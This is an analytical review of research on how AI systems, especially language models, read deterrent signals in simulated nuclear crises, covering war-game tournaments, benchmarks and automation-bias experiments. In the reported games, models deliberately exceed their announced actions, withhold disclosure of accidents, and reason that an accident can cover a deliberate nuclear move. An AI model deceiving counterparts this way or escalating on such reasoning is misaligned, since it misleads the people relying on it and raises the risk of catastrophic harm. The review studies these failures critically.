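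Johnson acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, because evidence about nuclear crises is scarce. Some of the argument also applies to people. He writes that stress limits leaders' empathy and that they interpret ambiguous information to fit what they already believe about an adversary. A fair comparison is therefore between software and frightened, tired officials.

Empathy can also mislead a person who assumes that the other side thinks about deterrence as he does. Zatsepina (2026) explains in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Russian doctrine treats deterrence as continuous in peace and war, combining military and non-military measures. Software built on Western assumptions could work as intended and still misread a Russian signal. Zatsepina also reports the counterargument that AI could help leaders explore an adversary's motives and likely red lines. She doubts that states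 trust one another enough for this to work, though her analysis is conceptual and does not test any system.

The rationalist reply to Johnson is that automation can remove the need for such interpretation. An adversary that believes a machine will respond, as with the autonomy settings in the RAND game, no longer has to guess whether a leader would lose his nerve. Johnson quotes Schelling's argument that an enemy has "less incentive" to test the sender's intentions when the response is more automatic.

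Schwartz and Horowitz also tested this by telling some respondents that Putin would decide whether to carry out the explicit nuclear threat, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points. In a second study of about 1,060 people, which used less emphatic wording, automation again made the threat more believable but no longer clearly reduced people's willingness to defy it. The members of parliament thought an attack about equally likely with or without automation, but were about 9 points less willing to support defying the automated threat.

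One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. If so, automation deterred them by making the danger harder to judge. That would support Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance more than the claim that automation makes threats clear. The experiment did not test whether a state can prove to an adversary that a weapon is in automatic mode, since respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on.

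The rationalist argument works best for acts that are never warnings, such as the missile attacks that trigger the Phalanx gun. In the British experiment, however, the Russian system would launch if it detected NATO deploying strike aircraft, even if NATO had sent them as a show of support and ordered them to turn back. People would find the threat clearer because the system would launch regardless of what NATO meant by the deployment.

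Johnson's argument is strongest for signals whose meaning depends on what the sender held back from doing, because an automatic response cannot answer a partial concession. It is weaker when the sides agree in advance how to measure restraint. For example, if a state promises to withdraw its ships beyond a certain line, software can count the ships at least as well as a person.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used a fixed rule to interpret silence from the leadership. Once switched on, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then tested whether its communications link to the leadership was working. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead, although a broken cable would have produced the same silence. It then passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide what the silence meant.

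## How language models read signals in simulated crises

Because a language model works with text, it should be more likely than any other automated reader to understand a deterrent signal. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London said that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that language models already advise human strategists.

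To study how language models read signals, researchers have mainly had them play leaders in invented crises. They then have to infer what a model understood from its choices, its forecasts and the reasons it writes down, which don't always agree.

### Models and human experts in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reported that all five models it tested escalated simulated conflicts in patterns that were hard to predict. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons. The models sometimes justified their actions by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

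*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both groups played a war game about a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an American AI-enabled weapon caused casualties among the militia, and China either sought to escalate or tried to preserve the status quo.

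China's posture changed the choices of both the human teams and all three models. Even these early models could therefore make some use of information about an adversary's aims, though the game described China's response in words, so nobody had to infer it from ship movements. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine.

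One version of the briefing told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Strangely, adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The simulated team members also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue. The Politburo heard both hawks and doubters before it settled its response to the 1973 alert, whereas a staff that relied on a simulated discussion like this would probably have heard only one side.

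The models were also poor at representing individuals. Describing all members of a team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. Brezhnev's reading of the 1973 alert depended on what he knew about Nixon himself, and these models seem badly suited to using that kind of knowledge.

### Payne's tournament

The models in Payne's 2026 study did form distinct pictures of their opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. He explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that he wanted to know how far a model would trust its enemy and what it would remember of earlier shocks.

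On every turn, each model goes through the same steps:

1. It assesses the situation, including whether the opponent's past announcements matched its actions.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move.
3. It issues a signal, which is a public statement of what it intends to do.
4. It chooses an action, which need not match the signal, from 30 options that run from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

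Both sides move at the same time. Each option has a numerical value that the models never see: 40 for large exercises, 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that makes the higher-valued move gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game outright.

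At nuclear levels, a move has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model chose. The model is told that this was an accident, but its opponent is shown only the higher move.

Unlike a real warning, a signal in the game reaches the opponent only on the next turn, together with the action it announced, so the opponent cannot respond in time to affect that action. Players can only compare past announcements with past actions to judge what sort of opponent they face. Conditional statements, such as a promise to retaliate if the other side advances, still apply to future moves when the opponent reads them, which makes them the closest thing in the game to a deterrent signal.

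### Forecasts and broken announcements

The forecasts are the best evidence of how well the models read each other, because each one has a right answer.

| Model making the forecast | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Too high by 6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Too low by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Too high by 55 | 51% | 8% |

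The scale makes some of these forecasts look more accurate than they were. Artillery exchanges are worth 60 points and all-out conventional war 100, so a model that predicted one when the opponent chose the other still counts as within 50 points. Payne also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, which might have predicted moves nearly as well.

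GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far its opponents would escalate, which is dangerous when an opponent means its threats. Gemini tended to overestimate escalation, which could lead it to mistake a warning for an attack. A state sending a signal would therefore need to know which model the other side was using.

Claude's actions worth less than 200 points matched its announcements in 84 per cent of cases. But 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced, as did 60 per cent of those above 500. Its opponents could have learned this pattern, because they could see its last five turns in full and received reminders of the worst breaches for longer. According to Payne, they still failed to adapt. They rated Claude's signals highly credible in 51 per cent of their assessments and not credible in only 8 per cent, almost the same shares as for GPT-5.2.

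GPT-5.2 noticed the habit in one assessment, writing that Claude would use its "discretion to jump rungs when it suits them". But in another it blamed the gap between Claude's words and actions on poor self-calibration, as if Claude had lost control of its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for restraint onto an opponent that overshot on purpose.

However, adapting was harder than the percentages suggest, because they group Claude's actions by how far it finally went, which an opponent could not know beforehand. Over all its turns, Claude exceeded its announcement by 50 points or more only about 18 per cent of the time. An opponent that believed Claude's announcements would usually have been right, and would have been wrong mostly on turns involving nuclear weapons.

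### When restraint looked like weakness

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of these games against other models. Its opponents correctly concluded that it would not fight back.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won six of the eight. Its opponents kept expecting restraint. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12, and GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out. Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". It also wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint, but it forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's major cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. It noted that repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but then forecast another threat.

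GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was a good guide to its behavior when it had time left, but a poor one on the last turn. Its opponents had information about the deadline and sometimes mentioned the danger in their output, but their forecasts gave it too little weight.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation in these endings, but his longest example doesn't quite fit. On turn 19 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of several nuclear strikes and chose that same action, which an accident then turned into strategic nuclear war. The announcement was honest, but the rules kept Gemini from seeing it until afterwards.

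The briefings also encouraged players to treat restraint as weakness. In one scenario, players read that others would interpret backing down as strategic weakness and that allies would then defect. In another, they read that the opponent was preparing a massive first strike and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A model that concluded from a quiet turn that its opponent was weak was therefore partly repeating its briefing. Claude opened one game of the first-strike scenario by pointing out significant gaps in the intelligence, and it held its forces at their starting positions.

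No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 per cent of moves). Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may have made concessions harder for the models than escalation, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. The scoring offers a simpler explanation, because a side that concedes loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much.

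No model in the tournament offered a concession, so none had to interpret one. The tournament therefore cannot show whether a language model would recognise a ceasefire proposal as sincere, although signals of restraint are the kind RAND expected machines to handle worst.

### Accidents taken for intent

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none ever did. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because its opponent would take both as parts of one plan. Payne found that models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. He compares this with the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

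The opponent saw nothing that distinguished an accident from a choice, so it could at best estimate how likely each was. Suppose that one in ten of a state's nuclear-level moves accidentally exceeds what it announced. If the state also deliberately exceeds its announcements in half of its other moves, then 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45), or 18 per cent, of the moves that exceed its announcements are accidents. If it does so deliberately in only one in twenty of its other moves, the share that are accidents rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.045), or 69 per cent.

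Treating an accident as intentional is sensible when the opponent often deliberately does more than it said it would, but a mistake when it rarely does. Both misinterpretations that Payne quotes concern accidents by Claude, which often did exceed its stated intentions on purpose, so they don't show that the models reasoned badly. A better test would be whether the models gave more benefit of the doubt to GPT-5.2, which rarely went further than it had said it would.

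A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the published totals count accidental escalations as the models' own behaviour. Only one of the three strategic nuclear wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The same objection may apply to the forecasts. If the recorded moves include accidents, a model that correctly predicted what its opponent would choose could still be scored as having made a large error.

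### What followed a nuclear threat

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. He gives three figures for how often the opponent de-escalated on the following turn:

| What the opponent was responding to | Cases | De-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level act, from an announcement upward | 268 | 25% |
| An act worth 450 points or more, according to the main text | Not given | 18% |
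| An act worth 450 points or more, according to an appendix | 28 | 14% |

The 25 per cent figure covers nuclear announcements, forward deployments, test explosions and threats as well as strikes. The 14 per cent figure covers only the 28 turns on which a model went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike and the game continued, and opponents de-escalated after four of them. The main text gives 18 per cent for what seems to be the same measure and doesn't explain the difference, but one more de-escalation would account for it. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 30 per cent.

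None of the three figures measures deterrence very well, because a threat counts as successful only if the opponent de-escalated. A deterrent signal succeeds when the adversary does not escalate further, so an opponent that stayed at the same level might have been deterred. Under the figures' rule, the American alert of 1973 would have counted as a failure if Soviet forces had remained at the same readiness.

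Conditional threats have the same problem. Payne counted 285 of them, and 77, or 27 per cent, preceded a de-escalation. After the other 208, the opponent either held steady or escalated, and Payne's total doesn't separate the two. It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 10 per cent would mean the threats had a considerable effect, while a rate of 40 per cent would mean they made matters worse.

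### The same question asked five times

It is hard to tell from a tournament whether a model would make the same choice again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by repeatedly asking eight models the same questions. CSIS built the benchmark with the company Scale AI, which states in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should support human judgement in national security and not replace it.

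Experts wrote 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, and the researchers put different nuclear-armed states in the deciding role. A model recommended one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. It answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25 per cent. Many disagreements were small, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But on 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 per cent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

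The models chose nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of their responses, with ERNIE lowest and GLM highest. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Greater consistency did not mean greater restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

Inconsistency matters because a state sending a signal has to predict the response. Suppose it is considering a bomber alert. It gains 10 if the adversary backs off, and loses 40 if the adversary mistakes the alert for an attack and escalates. The alert is worth ordering only if the chance of escalation is below 20 per cent.

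If the adversary's software always escalates in response to bombers, the state can discover this from a small alert and send a letter next time. Software that escalates at random in a quarter of cases is harder to detect. Three alerts in a row would pass without escalation 42 per cent of the time, and the state might conclude that alerts were safe. A human leader can also be erratic, but his rivals have usually had years of dealings with him in which to learn this.

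Some of this randomness comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which allows a good deal of chance. A cautious staff could ask the same question 25 times and take the majority answer, but this helps only if the model is usually right. If a model wrongly recommended escalation in 30 per cent of runs, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent for a model that was wrong in 70 per cent of runs.

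Voting would not remove the effect of wording either. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. A frightened officer might well describe a crisis in those terms. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, so two allied headquarters could get different advice about the same warning.

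Which state asked for advice made a larger difference. Averaged over all the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of responses when the adviser was working for North Korea and 10 per cent when it was working for the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, because states have different nuclear doctrines. When China was the state deciding, a quarter of the responses the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

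However, the benchmark's questions cover only what to do, not what an adversary meant. A model might interpret a warning the same way five times and still recommend different responses. The results therefore show that the model's advice is unstable, but not whether the instability comes from how it interprets the situation or how it chooses a response.

### Understanding, bias and instability

In the 2026 transcripts of Payne's games, Claude seemed able to interpret signals, although Johnson and other critics had expected software to fail at this because it lacks the empathy to grasp them. In one game, Claude suggested that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and chose to de-escalate. In another, it judged that its opponent's resolve over the territory was real even though the opponent's announcements about tactics were dishonest.

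The models' fluent talk about credibility is weak evidence that they understand it, because their training texts include much Cold War strategy. Their forecasts are stronger evidence. Claude's were within 50 points two-thirds of the time against opponents that behaved very differently from one another, which would be hard to do without some grasp of what those opponents were trying to do.

The models often recognised a relevant fact but didn't adjust their forecasts enough to account for it. GPT-5.2 saw that Claude jumped ahead of its announcements, Claude saw that GPT-5.2 might be desperate, and Gemini saw that false alarms might hide a real attack. This looks more like biased judgement than a failure to understand, and in the benchmark, their judgement also varied from one run to the next.

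The claim that automated readers lack understanding is too strong when applied to language models. These models may still judge signals less reliably than experienced people do. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested this, because neither gave the same material to human players. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but the models they used are now several generations old.

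A biased and unstable language model could be more dangerous than one that understood nothing. Officers would soon stop consulting a model that misread every warning, but they would find it easier to trust one that explains most warnings well, in the vocabulary they learned at staff college, even when it is wrong.

### What text simulations leave out

Real signals are seldom labelled. In Payne's game, a model reads that its opponent chose "Nuclear Posturing" and whether this matched or went beyond what the opponent had announced, so part of the interpretation is already supplied. In the 2014 Pentagon game, the American team had to decide for itself what the departing Chinese missiles meant.

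The answer choices are also artificial, and Jensen and colleagues point out that their five options leave out private signals, consultation with allies and requests for more information. In a small trial that added "none of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation. Across all the benchmark's subjects, the models proposed alternatives, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, that tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

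A game's objectives may matter even more. League and Dawson ran newer games in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives and not from the models' dispositions. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their design also differed from Payne's in letting the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

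In another exercise, the instructions penalised escalation instead of rewarding it, and the model showed more restraint. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near the Norwegian islands of Svalbard. The model kept up pressure with coast guard vessels, legal claims and an oil export ban, but never made a nuclear threat.

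Some players in that game complained that the model kept up its pressure whatever NATO did, which would mean it was hardly taking their moves into account, although it did react sharply when Norway tried to board the platform. They also had trouble working out its aims, as when it proposed an environmental conference that seemed to serve no Russian purpose. As with the one-ship blockade in the RAND game, people could not interpret the machine's move.

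In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) put more of the blame on the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats believable, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record might therefore give threats more weight than officials would. This explanation fits Gemini's forecasts, which were too high, better than GPT-5.2's, which were too low.

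Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that such games should be used to expose faults in models that might influence decisions, and that no result from one should inform crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. This seems right for the reading of signals. A single game can show that a model may identify the danger and still forecast restraint, but twenty-one games with unusual scoring are weak evidence of how often this would happen to a real staff.

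All the models in the tournament and the benchmark also predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which are much more capable. The closest thing to a newer test is informal and doesn't involve signals. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. In a version with real countries, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China, although only the names had changed. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same generation, did not weigh civilians by nationality as Sonnet did. If a bias can differ this much between two models of the same generation, Payne's percentages are a poor guide to how the newest models would read a threat.

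## How a misread signal leads to escalation

A biased forecast becomes dangerous only when it leads to a move that the adversary can see, because the adversary must then interpret that move and may also get it wrong. The path to escalation therefore has four steps: the AI system's reading of a signal, a recommendation or automatic action, a visible move, and the adversary's reading of that move. Whether errors go uncorrected for too long depends on how often people interrupt this sequence.

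In May 2024 China held a large exercise around Taiwan, Joint Sword-2024A, shortly after Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, took office. Taiwan reported significant Chinese air and naval activity, and governments in the region watched for signs of escalation. China might have been making a political point, trying to coerce or deter Taiwan, or preparing for a conflict. RSIS, which uses the exercise as its main example, stresses that this was not an AI crisis. But if automated systems were interpreting a similar exercise, the same ships and aircraft could lead to trouble in different ways.

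### A weapon that follows a rule

Suppose Taiwan has stationed armed drones along a line at sea, with orders to fire on any craft that crosses it. China holds a military exercise, mostly beyond the line, and the drones do nothing. Then a Chinese surveillance drone with a navigation fault drifts across. A Taiwanese drone follows its orders literally and shoots it down before anyone has time to ask whether it was lost.

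Chinese commanders see the shooting but not the rule that triggered it, so they may conclude that Taiwan's leaders have decided to fight. If Chinese ships have their own rule to fire on any weapon that has just fired, they will return fire within seconds. At ten seconds per move, the two sides would make six moves in a minute, about as long as a Patriot crew had in 2003 to make one decision.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's moves and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour. The comparison makes rapid escalation plausible, but the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed like a fall in share prices.

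### A warning that a person must approve

In the second version, a decision-support system warns that the exercise looks different from earlier ones, and an officer must approve any response. He disperses aircraft to other airfields and sends out more surveillance flights, but doesn't order anyone to fire. RSIS points out that an opponent may mistake extra surveillance for a search for targets, and may see a deployment meant to keep options open as preparation to escalate. China puts its missile units on alert, and the system detects this.

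Suppose the system had put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. Its model puts the chance of missile units going on alert at 90 per cent before an attack and 20 per cent during an ordinary exercise. The alert therefore raises its estimate to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or 33 per cent. But the dispersal has made an alert likely even if China plans no attack. If that likelihood is now 80 per cent, the estimate should be 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.72), or 11 per cent. The system's estimate is too high because it counts a reaction to its own side's precaution as new evidence of an attack.

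An AI system can mistake an adversary's reaction to its own side's measures for an unprovoked move. People can make this mistake too, and RSIS warns of leaders responding to reactions that their own measures provoked. But an officer who has dispersed his aircraft at least knows that he did so. The software can take the dispersal into account only if someone has entered the order and its designers have provided for such effects.

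### Why precautions seem safe

The officer may approve the dispersal without believing the warning. If an unnecessary alert does 1 unit of harm and being caught unprepared does 100, an alert is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 per cent. But if the alert also has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a war that would not otherwise have happened, and that war would do 200 units of harm, the alert's expected harm rises from 1 to 5 and the threshold rises to about 5 per cent. An officer who ignores the adversary's reaction will order alerts when the chance of an attack is only 2 or 3 per cent, which leaves his own side worse off even if the warning system's estimates are accurate.

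This version leaves more chances to stop because the events take hours instead of seconds. Staff can wait for more information, check a second source, or listen to a colleague who doubts the warning, as Soviet officers doubted the false alarm of September 1983. Short deadlines weaken these checks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that speed also pushes people towards intuitive judgements and away from deliberate ones.

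A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two independent systems that each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of exercises would both do so in only 0.25 per cent. If they rely on the same satellite images, the figure could be close to 5 per cent, and their agreement would make people more confident in the alarm for no good reason.

### Systems in service in 2026

Armed forces already use decision-support systems that could give the first warning in such a crisis, though the documented uses are mostly finding, tracking and selecting targets.

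| System | User | Documented functions |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | United States | Combines sensor data, detects and tracks objects, helps identify targets |
| Delta, GisArta and Kropyva | Ukraine | Combine battlefield sensor data, answer queries and make recommendations |
| Gospel and Lavender | Israel | Recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants |

Most of these descriptions come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Neither that paper nor RSIS describes any of the systems as judging what an adversary state intends. An officer who sees an unusual number of ships on a Maven display still has to decide what they are doing there.

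Maven has spread quickly. More than 100,000 people used it by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), and every Marine Corps command gained access in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). This may have removed some ways to cross-check an analysis, though the older systems were never very independent if they drew on the same data.

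Maven's main attraction is speed. Kahn and colleagues write that an American corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. According to Keating, US officials told reporters that the language model Claude was also widely used in that campaign. Faster information could give a staff more time to think about a warning, or it could lead commanders to expect a decision sooner.

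American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons. Dispersing aircraft is not a use of force, so a staff could follow both policies and still alarm China by doing it.

### Do officers trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, as the Patriot crews of 2003 seem to have done. Overriding correct advice can also kill people, so an officer's scepticism makes people safer only when the system is wrong. Kahn and colleagues write that when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

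In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under and from nine countries, who had done the same exercise in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers designed half of the types of advice to be wrong.

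In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it into a wrong answer 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was the more common problem. This figure probably exaggerates distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the roughly 524 expected if the researchers counted every easy trial with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9), so many people who "rejected" correct advice had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

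The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the testing resembles the real task. But if an intent classifier was tested on simulated flights, people told that it was "extensively tested" could trust it too much in a crisis.

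The participants were also cadets rather than serving officers, and in the easy trials they could check the advice against a guide to aircraft shapes. Kahn and colleagues left the harder trials out of their measure of automation bias because one identifying feature was hidden, so nobody could verify the answer. Staff officers judging the purpose of an exercise near Taiwan are in much the same position. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the system has raised no alarm. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate. Staff might therefore find it very hard to doubt software that had correctly classified twenty exercises in a row as harmless.

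Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This is evidence against the idea that officials will accept whatever a computer recommends, although the same reluctance would be harmful if the AI's warning were true.

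Christopher Whyte's *Bolts from the blue* suggests that people's caution depends on the AI's role. According to the VCU Wilder School's summary, Whyte ran two large simulations in which military and policy professionals faced a crisis without AI, with AI as a support tool, or with AI that could make decisions by itself. Participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as people usually do in a crisis when it only supported them. The officer in the Taiwan example has a support tool, so he might give its warning no special scrutiny.

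Horowitz's article on strategic stability offers a way to reconcile these results. Users tend to overrate a technology when it is new and exciting, which encourages automation bias, and may underrate it after it has improved. He also doubts that armed forces will be as reckless as many forecasts assume, because they want systems that work and leaders dislike losing control over escalation. He worries most about states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, since they have the strongest reason to automate their warning and response.

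### Retaliation for a machine's mistake

Automation may also change how the other side responds. In the second part of their study, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg asked the experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* appears to draw on this research when it reports that experts forgive machine errors less readily than human ones. It adds that a possible motive is the wish to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine".

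These results suggest that if a government's weapon fires by mistake, blaming the software to calm the other side could backfire. However, they concern American experts imagining American deaths, and Chinese officials might react differently to the loss of an uncrewed drone. RAND expected the loss of a machine to create less pressure for revenge than the loss of a crew. Both findings could be true, because RAND's is about whether people were lost, while these results are about whether a person or a machine killed them.

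Keating took part in a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution that simulated such an accident. He and other players advised China's president on whether to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of Chinese ships near Taiwan. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests, and every group chose to keep a human in the loop. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. American politicians then demanded retaliation, and the crisis came close to war. The organisers had scripted the malfunction, so the game provides no evidence about how often human approval would prevent one. It does support Horowitz's view that people are reluctant to hand over control, at least among the Washington staffers and China specialists who played.

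### The CSIS crisis games

In the CSIS games of early 2023, 29 players advised Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups. One group had an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that Purple had such systems. Their briefings were otherwise the same. Over three rounds, Purple moved from a crisis to limited strikes and then to attacks across the region.

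CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in their overall strategy, the pressure they applied in the first round, the parts of Purple's forces they chose to attack, or the risk of nuclear escalation they perceived. Most players in both groups combined diplomacy with other measures. This is weak evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes people reckless. With only 14 or 15 players in each group, even if 30 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other chose an option, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance about one time in five.

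The only significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose harsher conventional attacks, reasoning that a hard blow might end the fighting sooner. The informed players struck more narrowly and talked about signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders. Not knowing how a rival uses AI may therefore be dangerous once fighting has begun. But CSIS reports about six comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 per cent.

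The games provide little evidence about misreading because Purple's moves followed a script whatever Green did, so no software could misread a signal and no player could correct a misreading. In discussion, players worried that if Green sent more surveillance aircraft and sensors, Purple's automated warning systems might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Some thought this unlikely, because software that had learned from past deployments would treat war as a rare event. That reasoning holds for software trained on the peacetime record, but attacks made up 18 per cent of the samples used to train one of the published aircraft classifiers.

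The less informed group wanted to send the extra surveillance partly to find out whether Purple had AI that might misread its intentions. Some of its members feared that Purple would respond by deploying its own forces. They decided the information was worth the risk.

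## Ways to reduce misreading

A state can make its signals harder to mistake instead of provoking a rival's software to see how it reacts, a risky approach that some players in the CSIS game were willing to take. The rival can design its software to interpret signals less hastily. Some measures also need rules that both states follow. Researchers have hardly tested whether any of these measures reduce the misreading of signals, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning and on evidence from related problems.

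### Telling the other side in advance

Prior notification changes what the reader of a signal expects before its sensors detect anything. For example, an air force that plans to fly twelve bombers towards a disputed island can tell the other side in advance how many will fly, when, and where they will turn back.

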